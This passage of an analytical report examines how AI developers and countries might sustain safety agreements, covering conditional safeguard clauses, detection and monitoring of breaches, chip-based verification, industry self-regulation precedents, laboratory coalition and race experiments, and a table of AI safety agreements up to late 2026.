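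Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original commitments excellent but thinks neither company is providing the full access it promised. A pledge to match a rival is worth less when both companies can decide afterwards what counts as a match. The companies could have avoided this by agreeing on a list of systems and documents that evaluators must be able to see.

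Letting in evaluators is a useful step in a gradual process because it makes later promises easier to check. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as expecting voluntary talks on standards to go better with permanent evaluators in place. The step is also partly irreversible, because Anthropic could end METR's access but couldn't take back what METR had already learned.

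Amodei orders possible agreements between governments from easiest to hardest, starting with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next come testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a substantial limit on the overall pace of development. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, by contrast, the largest step comes first and the steps never end. If a plan has a known last step, the parties can't be rewarded later for taking it. If they don't expect to take it, the step before it loses its reward too, and the plan can unravel from the end.

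Speed limits can avoid this problem because they are reversible. If a rival speeds up, a developer can punish it by speeding up too, even at the last step. This is a reason for developers to start with small commitments on anything they can't take back, such as disclosure, and make larger ones on speed. Limits may still not slow research itself. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

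By November, Amodei was relying more on legislation. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also said Anthropic had begun to follow the framework voluntarily. OpenAI had written in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that the pace of AI innovation should be decided democratically, not by any single company. A law that covers every domestic developer works like a participation clause that none of them can waive, because each knows that the others are bound when it is. The law wouldn't bind developers abroad, so the plan still needs its last step.

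### If a rival drops its safeguards

Some developers have made their own safety policies conditional on what others do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind set a looser condition in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, stating that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic had given a similar warning before it dropped its pledge to pause.

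The argument for these clauses is that one developer's safeguards may achieve little once a rival has released the same dangerous capability without them. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from one model, blocking the request on another does less good. The argument is much weaker when the danger is losing control of the model, because a second poorly controlled system adds its own danger whatever the rival has done.

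Such a clause could also deter a rival from dropping its safeguards, much as price-matching promises deter price cuts. Kalai and colleagues note that when sellers promise to match any competitor's price, charging the monopoly price can become each seller's best strategy, because nobody can win customers by undercutting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a clause that guaranteed a response in kind would likewise remove the temptation to break the rule.

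But the clauses above permit a response without requiring one. A rival might conclude that OpenAI would keep its safeguards anyway to protect its reputation, or that it would have dropped them even without a clause. In either case, the clause would not deter that rival. It may only make it easier for a developer to do what it already wanted to do.

The clauses can also spread a breach. Suppose all five developers in the safety example have signed, and one then cuts its effort to 1. If the other four keep to the standard that is best for them, total effort is 17. If they also drop to 1, total effort is 5. Dropping to 1 would be a very bad response if the threat of it was never going to deter the first developer.

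Mistakes could start the same process. If each of the five developers had an independent 5 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival had released a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would relax its safeguards by mistake in a given year would be about 23 percent. The others would then have a real breach to respond to. When every developer's policy depends on the others', all keeping their safeguards and all dropping them are both self-consistent outcomes.

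A milder response would deter a breach nearly as well. If the four other developers each cut their effort to 2.9, the defector would get 12.1, less than the 12.5 it had before. The four would get about 8.4 each, compared with 9 if they carried on at their best standard and 4.5 if they abandoned their safeguards. The threat would be worth making if they thought it had at least about a 15 percent chance of preventing a breach. Total effort after a breach would be 12.6, compared with 5 if the four abandoned their safeguards.

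OpenAI's 2025 clause had some of this restraint, since the company also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But it left OpenAI to judge whether the conditions had been met, and commercial pressure makes it hard for a developer to judge that well. An outside evaluator could confirm the breach first, and the clause could allow the developer to relax only the safeguard that the rival had made pointless. The example still assumes that somewhat weaker safeguards remain useful. Where they don't, relaxing them harms the public as well as penalizing the rival, and developers would do better to find a penalty that doesn't weaken their own safeguards.

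## Can a breach be detected and punished in time?

Threats of retaliation work only if the other developers find out about a breach while they can still respond. A developer that breaks a shared standard gains until the others find out, then loses because they stop cooperating or punish it in some other way. The standard holds if the later loss is at least as large as the earlier gain.

### How long can detection take?

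Suppose two developers face the earlier prisoner's dilemma every month. Each gets 3 while both keep the rule. A developer that breaks it gets 4 for $L$ months, until its rival notices and breaks it too. Both then get 2 a month for good. With a monthly discount factor of $\delta$, the rule holds if

$$(4-3)\,\frac{1-\delta^L}{1-\delta}\;\le\;(3-2)\,\frac{\delta^L}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is the gain of 1 a month before the rival responds, and the right side is the loss of 1 a month afterwards. The inequality simplifies to $\delta^L\ge\tfrac12$. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9.

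| Months until the rival responds | Gain from breaking the rule | Later loss | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.00 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.71 | 7.29 | Yes |
| 6 | 4.69 | 5.31 | Yes |
| 7 | 5.22 | 4.78 | No |
| 12 | 7.18 | 2.82 | No |

Cooperation fails once the delay passes about six and a half months. If the payoff from breaking the rule alone were 6 a month instead of 4, the limit would be under three months. With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit would be nearly six years.

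Even a patient developer should use a monthly discount factor no higher than 0.9 if it sees a 10 percent chance each month of the race ending for good, because a punishment that arrives after the race is over has no effect on it. Without that risk, a factor of 0.9 would seem very low for a large company. Faster AI progress brings the end of the race closer, which leaves less time to catch a developer that cheats.

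Detection can be slower on average and still deter a breach if its timing is unpredictable. If a rival has a fixed 11 percent chance of discovering the breach each month, discovery takes nine months on average, yet that chance is enough to deter the breach. A fixed delay of nine months would not deter it. Later months count for less, so a developer that cheats loses more from being caught early than it gains from being caught late.

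The rival's punishment can be temporary. If it responds after three months, five months of racing is enough to wipe out the gain, and both can then return to the rule. If it responds after six months, the punishment has to last 21 months. Short punishments are better when developers can make mistakes. With permanent punishment and a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each month, two honest developers would have a 38 percent chance of ending up in a race within two years.

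### What can rivals see?

Releases are the easiest to check, since rivals can test a new model as soon as it is on sale. Large computing clusters are also hard to hide because they need buildings, power connections and huge numbers of chips. But a cluster's size shows only what its owner could do with it. As Gan points out in his model of racing developers, serving customers, improving capabilities and researching safety all use the same chips. A developer could therefore move computing power from customers to training without any change visible from outside.

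The pace of progress is also a poor guide to effort. In the same model, a developer that cuts the share of its computing power spent on capability research from 50 to 25 percent takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to reach the final milestone. Growing computing power makes up for much of the cut. Rivals who saw only a developer's releases would struggle to tell whether it had halved its effort or run into technical trouble.

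Internal models are harder to observe than deployed ones, and a developer that cheats secretly can use the lag between building and deploying them to get ahead. Apart from the developer's own staff, perhaps only embedded evaluators would notice. Safety effort is even harder to observe. An auditor can count safety researchers and check their budget without learning whether their work is any good, and accidents may be too rare to show it. If skimping on safety doubled the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 to 4 percent, a careless developer would still have an 82 percent chance of going five years without one, compared with 90 percent for a careful developer.

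The need to detect breaches is a reason to write standards around things outsiders can check, such as whether an evaluator tested a model before its release. But developers might then follow the rule on releases while still racing to develop models internally.

### Punishing only those who promised

Punishing every developer that takes a risk could stop work that is worth the risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that promised to be safe and then broke that promise.

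Han and colleagues model pairs of developers racing through about 100 steps for a prize of 10,000. Safe development costs 1 per round and has a speed of 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and has a speed of 1.5, but it may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Each round, the two developers also split a market worth 4 in proportion to their speeds. Before racing, they can promise each other to develop safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both promise. The model includes five strategies.

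| Strategy | Promises to be safe? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always safe |
| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Safe if both promised, otherwise unsafe |
| Punisher | Yes | Same as the conditional cooperator, but also slows down a cheat |

A punishment typically lowers the cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. It also slows the punisher by 0.3 or, in the more severe case, by 1, which stops it completely. Han and colleagues calculate which strategies spread in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy the most successful among them.

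The results depend on the chance that unsafe development ends in disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Better for the developers as a group | Without promises or punishment | With promises and punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33 percent | Unsafe | Unsafe | Open risk-takers dominate |
| 33 to 78 percent | Safe | Unsafe | Punishers dominate at the lower end, independent safe developers at the upper end |
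| Above 78 percent | Safe | Safe | Independent safe developers dominate |

The boundaries are $1-1/s$ and $1-1/(3s)$, where $s$ is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, two unsafe developers win prizes at a higher average rate than two safe ones if disaster occurs less than a third of the time.

If developers punish all unsafe conduct and lose little by doing so, they suppress risk-taking even where the risk is low. If they lose a lot by punishing, much unsafe development remains where the risk is moderate. Letting developers promise to act safely helps with both problems. Where the risk is low, they can openly decline to promise and avoid punishment. Where it is moderate, declining brings little advantage, because punishers act unsafely towards anyone who hasn't promised. Some developers still break their promises when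 punishers lose a lot by punishing. The results are similar if an institution does the punishing, though halving the penalty makes it less effective where the risk is moderate.

In the model, a 30 percent chance of disaster is acceptable because only the developer that took the risk is harmed. That might suit a product that could fail and ruin its maker. If the disaster could also kill members of the public, the acceptable risk would be far lower, and it would be much harder to justify letting developers opt out. The model also assumes that nobody can cheat undetected. Developers have few obvious ways to slow down a rival, and doing so together could attract antitrust scrutiny. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that this scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation.

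### When the time to respond shrinks

A pause can become harder to police the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that have agreed to stop improving their most capable AI while continuing safety research. One is six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. The leader would therefore have 12 months to find out and restart.

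In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if the other responds in time. Monitors discover a secret programme at an average rate of $m$ per month, so it escapes discovery for a window of $w$ months with probability $e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$1+2.2\,e^{-mw}\le 2.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ge\frac{0.383}{w}$$

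This is the deterrence condition. The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring, which is the participation condition. Monitoring at a rate of $m$ per month costs each of them $27m$, and pausing is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. This leaves less time to respond, even though the gap in capability stays the same.

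| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Monitoring rate needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last at least 31.8 months, but at twice the cost it could not start. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. If both countries made a verified promise to do the same amount of safety research, the limit would rise to 25.5 months, because the pause would be more valuable to both.

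At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating has only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time. So a country that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued winning more than the model assumes, would probably succeed.

The threat to restart must also be credible. Fear of catastrophe helps bring the parties to an agreement, but it can also make them unwilling to enforce it. When Gan uses the risks from the scenario behind his model, racing has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breach. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement then works until month 10.4.

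Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, so the 6.89 months is not an estimate for companies or countries. The window would probably shrink for companies too, since developers that paused training might keep receiving chips they had already ordered. Companies could have less time than countries if they are more evenly matched. In Gan's model, a follower with the same computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

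Developers in one country also have the advantage of answering to a government that can inspect and penalize them, so nobody has to restart a race to punish a breach. Embedded evaluators could make monitoring cheaper, and halving its cost would let Gan's agreement start even between those two more evenly matched rivals. A standard could also limit the growth of computing power, which would keep the window from shrinking in this way.

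### Should chips report a breach or prevent it?

Hardware could do some of the monitoring. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, consider AI chips with a secure processor that can prove how the chip has been used. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only provide evidence, so a country can still break the rules, but the others should find out quickly. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work.

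Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than blocking because it gives the first defector a smaller advantage. With verification, the other side can start racing as soon as it learns of a breach. If chips were blocked instead, a country that had secretly found a way around the block could race while its rival's chips remained locked.

Their model gives each side a payoff of 1 if both cooperate, $U$ if it wins a race, and 0 if it loses or there is a catastrophe. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability $d$, and otherwise the first to defect wins with probability $q$, the agreement is stable when

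$$U(1-d)\,q<1$$

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. Fast verification would keep that chance close to 50 percent. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent, which leaves little room for slow detection. If the risk of catastrophe is above 50 percent, the agreement is stable even when the first defector is sure to win any race that avoids catastrophe.

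A ruleset would be better than verification if a breach of only a few hours could give one side a decisive advantage, which Aarne and Petrie consider unlikely at present. Verification also leaves everyone with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a breakdown of the agreement could lead to a sudden and dangerous race.

Either system would need physical inspections to detect tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one new device in a thousand, which would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. They are writing about states, but companies face a similar problem. A developer would have good reason to fear a rule that still bound its own chips after a rival had escaped it. Since developers buy chips from few suppliers, they might at least find it easier than hostile states to agree on a reporting system.

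### Exclusion from future deals

Excluding a developer from future deals could punish a breach without restarting the race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an organisation that would arrange deals between developers to share computing power, data and research findings. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research. If two developers secretly made a deal to avoid the fee, the organisation would exclude them from future deals.

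Suppose a developer expects one deal a year, each worth $50 million to it before paying its $10 million share of the fee. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, avoiding one fee saves it $10 million, but exclusion costs it $360 million in future deals. Kapelko expects the threat of exclusion to be especially strong in a small group whose members will keep dealing with one another, as diamond traders do.

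A small group also loses a large share of its possible partnerships when it excludes a member. Excluding one of five developers reduces the number of possible pairs from ten to six, so the others may be tempted to let it back in. Kapelko accepts that the threat of exclusion is weak until enough developers have joined.

The proposal also punishes developers for unpaid fees rather than for breaking a safety standard, so a developer could pay every fee and still train dangerous models. The matchmaker could instead exclude developers that broke the standard, which would help when detection is slow. In this section's first example, a 12-month delay made breaking the rule worthwhile. It would no longer be worthwhile if the developer also lost deals worth at least 1.54 a month, about half of what it earned by cooperating.

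The deals would speed up the race. Kapelko wants the fee to match the expected harm from this acceleration, but there is no agreed way to estimate that harm. Some of the research the fees pay for could also improve capabilities, and if too much of it did, arranging more deals would not let safety catch up. Government AI programmes could also ignore the matchmaker, and governments could encourage their companies to do the same.

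### Two industries that policed themselves

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management practices, in 1988, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association had to sign up, but in the early years there were no outside audits and the association did not punish poor performance.

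King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of chemical firms that had joined the industry's Responsible Care programme with those of firms that had not. They found no evidence that members had improved faster, and some evidence that members had improved more slowly. Members could benefit from the programme's reputation whether or not they met its standards. The trade association later required outside certification.

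The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident, had much stronger support. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect plants and rate them. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the heads of other utilities, who can put pressure on a poor performer. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

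INPO needed this support at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had acted. According to Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little success. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the leaders of the utility, whose top executives soon left.

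It is hard to say how much of the nuclear industry's later improvement was due to INPO, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Still, the comparison suggests that a shared standard needs inspections and penalties as well as members. Gan notes that the White House Accord provides for audits but sets no penalties.

AI developers would also be harder to police than nuclear utilities. In INPO's early years, most utilities had regional monopolies, so they could share safety information without losing customers to one another. A developer can keep a model secret for months, which a utility could not do with a reactor.

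## How do people behave in coalition and race experiments?

The nuclear utilities created a body that could put pressure on all of them. Economists have tested whether people in a laboratory will do something similar when anyone can stay out and still benefit. Other experiments put people in a race where the faster option is also riskier.

### Refusing a partial coalition

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put 88 people in Amsterdam into groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could contribute any number of them to a shared pot. Each point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points, or 0.65 in another treatment. Contributing therefore left the contributor with fewer points but raised the group's total.

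Before contributing, players said whether they would join an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. The volunteers then learned how many of them there were, and the organisation formed only if they all approved it. The organisation cost its members 2 points in total. The table shows the payoffs if outsiders contribute nothing.

| Members | Member gets (return 0.4) | Outsider gets (return 0.4) | Member gets (return 0.65) | Outsider gets (return 0.65) |
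|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 38.3 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

If players care only about their own points, the theory favours the smallest organisation that gives its members more than 20 points, which has three members at the lower return and two at the higher one. But about three quarters of the organisations that formed had all four members. Players were very reluctant to approve smaller ones, even though these would have earned them more than having no organisation.

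Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal payoffs. At the lower return, a member of a three-person organisation gets 3.3 points more than it would with no organisation, but 20.7 fewer than the outsider. A player who would give up a sixth of a point to remove one point of that gap will refuse. At the higher return, only a player who would give up almost nine tenths of a point will refuse.

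Self-interested developers would probably waive a minimum participation clause after a refusal. The people in this experiment, however, often wouldn't settle for a partial organisation, which made staying out much less attractive. But they also often went without an organisation. When at least one player volunteered, an organisation formed in 43 percent of rounds at the lower return and 61 percent at the higher one. By the final rounds, between 70 and 100 percent of groups had one.

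Fairness may not be the whole explanation. Since the groups stayed together between rounds, a patient player who cared nothing about fairness might also refuse a partial organisation in one round to push the outsider into joining in the next.

### Letting members choose how much to commit

A laboratory experiment has tested a game close to the safety example earlier in this report. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) gave 500 students in Magdeburg the same payoffs on a different scale, where a contribution of 5 corresponds to an effort of 1 in our example. The students played in groups of ten for ten paid rounds. A selfish player acting alone should contribute 5, while the group does best if everyone contributes 50. The theory predicts a coalition of three.

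Each treatment had 100 students. In some treatments, the rules fixed what coalition members had to contribute. In others, each member proposed a minimum contribution, and all members had to contribute at least the lowest amount proposed.

| Treatment | Average number of members | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition, everyone contributes freely | – | 12.3 |
| Members must contribute what is best for the coalition | 3.5 | 12.1 |
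| Members must contribute half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Members set their own minimum | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| All ten must take part and set a minimum | 10 | 22.1 |

A weaker standard did not attract more members as predicted, although the prediction of three members was fairly accurate. Halving the required contribution should have raised the stable coalition size from three to six, but slightly fewer students joined and contributions fell. This is evidence against broad, shallow agreements, at least when the participants don't set the terms themselves.

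More students joined when members could set the terms after seeing how many had joined. On average, these coalitions contributed 83 percent of what would have been best for their members, and larger coalitions chose looser terms. Students were also less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum. Strictness and membership therefore traded off, but only when members chose the terms themselves. A developer might likewise be more willing to enter talks about a standard than to sign a finished text.

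Under the lowest-proposal rule, one cautious or confused member can hold down everyone's contribution. Even when all ten members took part, the average contribution was less than half of the ideal 50. Some groups did reach the ideal, and contributions rose over time, whereas they fell when everyone contributed freely. The evidence that groups did better when members set their own minimum than when they contributed freely is fairly weak, because there were only ten groups per treatment.

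In a later article, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), the same economists conclude that voluntary coalitions do less well than compulsory participation, much as the pessimistic theories predict. Changing the voting rule doesn't seem to solve this problem. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares unanimity, qualified majority and simple majority. The rule affected how many people joined and how much they committed, but made no significant difference to overall welfare.

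### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In these experiments, every extra contribution did some good. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a different problem in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), where a group suffers a catastrophe unless its total contributions reach a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold usually contributed enough to avoid the catastrophe, and uncertainty about its severity made little difference. But cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was.

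Suppose each of five developers would lose 30 in a catastrophe and gives up 1 for each unit of safety effort it makes. If they know that a total of 50 units will prevent the catastrophe, they are in an assurance game. When four of them supply 10 each, the fifth does better by supplying the last 10, because it gives up 10 to avoid losing 30.

Now suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each extra unit of effort lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 1.5 to the five developers together but only 0.3 to the one that makes the effort, so none of them supplies any. The developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma, although the catastrophe is as bad as before.

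Cooperation is still possible when the uncertainty is smaller. If the amount needed is between 40 and 60, each unit in that range lowers the risk by five percentage points, which is worth 1.5 to the developer that supplies it. All five developers can then sustain a total of 60. In this example, cooperation is possible when the range is at most 30 units wide.

AI developers are probably much closer to the wide range, because nobody knows which capability level is dangerous. They could write an exact safety threshold into a standard, but they still would not know where the real danger begins. A developer that went slightly past the agreed level would expect to raise the risk only slightly, so fear of catastrophe alone would do little to stop it, and the standard would need inspections and penalties. Better research on dangerous capabilities could also help by narrowing the range, even if it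 never found an exact point.

### An AI race with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 people finished. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

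Each player earned 1 point a round if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. So if the maximum was 60 percent and the winner had been unsafe half the time, the chance was 30 percent. Tied players faced the same risk, but a player who finished behind faced none.

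The following table gives expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Each gets if both are always safe | Each gets if both are always unsafe | A player gets by being unsafe once against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players would do much better if they always stayed safe than if they always raced. But a single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who stays safe, and it carries little risk even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

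That may be why raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent had no detectable effect, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that it would make people act more safely. From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both treatments. When the maximum was 10 percent, they chose it 64 percent of the time. That comparison is less reliable, because the researchers added the 10 percent treatment later and its participants came from a different mix of countries. A separate test of people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

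The rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds of a player choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, in a model that also accounted for race position and the player's own last choice. This suggests people respond in kind, which they must do for any threat of retaliation to work. It also means one unsafe choice can set off others.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the fullest model, when both players had just been safe, being a step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a model that excluded the player's first choice. When a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance and describe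 them as exploratory.

The game's rules may also have produced some of the effect. A player who is too far behind to catch up can't suffer a setback, so the unsafe option has a higher payoff for that player. A real developer in last place could still be harmed if it lost control of its model.

### Private risk and shared risk

The setback in this race harms only the player who took the risk. This could describe a company whose faulty product ruins its reputation. The experiment doesn't test the models of shared hazard discussed earlier, in which a catastrophe also destroys what careful rivals have built.

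Making the risk shared could make players more careful or less careful. A trailing player might take more care because it would no longer be exempt from a disaster. But a player's own caution would no longer protect it, so it would have less to gain from staying safe while its rival was reckless. People might also hold back to avoid hurting each other, or blame their rival and race harder. None of these possibilities includes harm to the public, who are not players in the game.

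### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the two-player race with seven language models and compared their play with the human data. Average rates of unsafe play over the first five rounds varied widely.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent |
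| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent |
| People | 56 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83 percent |

GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but it hardly reacted to what its rival had just done, which was the main thing people reacted to. Most of the models also varied their play less than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three. Claude Opus 5 responded much more sharply to the maximum risk than people did, and was unsafe almost all the time when it was low and almost never when it was high.

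Telling an AI model to play as someone with a high rather than a low tolerance for risk raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured tolerance for risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

Unsafe behavior showed no steady trend across races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The payoffs changed along with the number of players, so these results are weak evidence about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

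It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, was tested separately. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the comparison might have done better, but a model can make a sensible-looking choice without keeping track of the race. These results are a poor guide to how people would behave and an even poorer guide to how companies would behave.

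### From volunteers to companies

Experiments with students or online volunteers are useful for testing whether a theory's reasoning holds when real people face its incentives. If a weaker standard fails to attract students in a simple game built to make it attractive, it would be unwise to assume it will attract companies. Comparisons between treatments are also more informative than absolute rates, so a 56 percent rate of unsafe choices in an experiment doesn't mean AI developers will be unsafe 56 percent of the time.

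The small stakes matter most for the findings on fairness. Participants in Amsterdam earned about €24 over 20 rounds, so refusing a three-person organisation cost each of them well under a euro. A developer's directors would find it harder to justify to investors turning down a deal worth billions because a rival was getting a better one. However, the outsider in Amsterdam took nothing from the members, whereas a developer that stays outside a safety standard may take customers from those that join, which gives them a commercial reason to refuse as well.

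The experiments also leave out several ways in which companies differ from volunteers. Companies have lawyers, time to think and long experience of each other's conduct. They may make fewer mistakes, but they can also disagree internally, and the people negotiating may not be those who decide how fast to train.

The two coalition experiments leave much of the theory of irreversible coalitions untested. Players decided at the same time whether to join and could choose again in the next round, so nobody could refuse first and permanently, leaving the others to sign without them. Only one coalition could form, so neither experiment tested whether players would split into several. Groups always had four members in one experiment and ten in the other, so we don't know whether five players would cooperate fully where four do not. Members also could not pay an outsider to join later.

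A version of the Amsterdam game could test the most important of these predictions. One player would declare in the first round that it was staying out permanently, and the other three would then decide whether to form an organisation without it. Refusing could no longer persuade the outsider to join, so a selfish player would have no reason to refuse. If the three refused anyway, a developer that hoped to gain by rejecting a standard first might be making a mistake.

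## Which coalitions have AI developers formed, and have members complied?

Between July 2023 and December 2026, AI developers joined six safety agreements and planned a seventh. Each of the seven leaves out at least one company that trains powerful models, whereas players in the Amsterdam experiment often refused to form an organisation that left someone out.

| Agreement | Members | Notable absentees | What members promised | Who checks | How a member can leave |
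|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | xAI | Joint safety research, shared good practice and, from 2025, warnings about threats and flaws | Nobody outside the Forum | By giving up membership |
| White House commitments (July 2023) | 16 companies by July 2024, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | xAI | Eight measures, including testing before release and protecting models from theft | Nobody | No procedure |
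| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at first and later 20, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | DeepSeek | To publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and to stop if they could not stay below them | Each company checks itself | No procedure, but a company can rewrite its framework |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | More than two dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI signed one chapter of three | Meta, DeepSeek | Measures on transparency, copyright and safety that help show compliance with the EU's AI Act | The EU's AI Office | It can stop following the code, but the Act still applies |
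| White House Accord (29 September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Microsoft, Amazon | Four layers of controls and audits | Each company's board committee and the auditor it hires | No procedure |
| Paris call (9 November 2026) | Ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | Google, Meta | Independent testing, early warnings and ways to shut models down | Unclear | No known procedure |
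| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Meta, at least at first | Common rules on testing, incident reports and auditors | Perhaps the Authority | Undecided |

### From Washington to Brussels

Seven companies were the first to sign the White House commitments in 2023. Apple became the sixteenth signatory a year later, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet Biden Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies intended their promises to last until a law covered the same issues, but they didn't appoint anyone to check whether they kept them.

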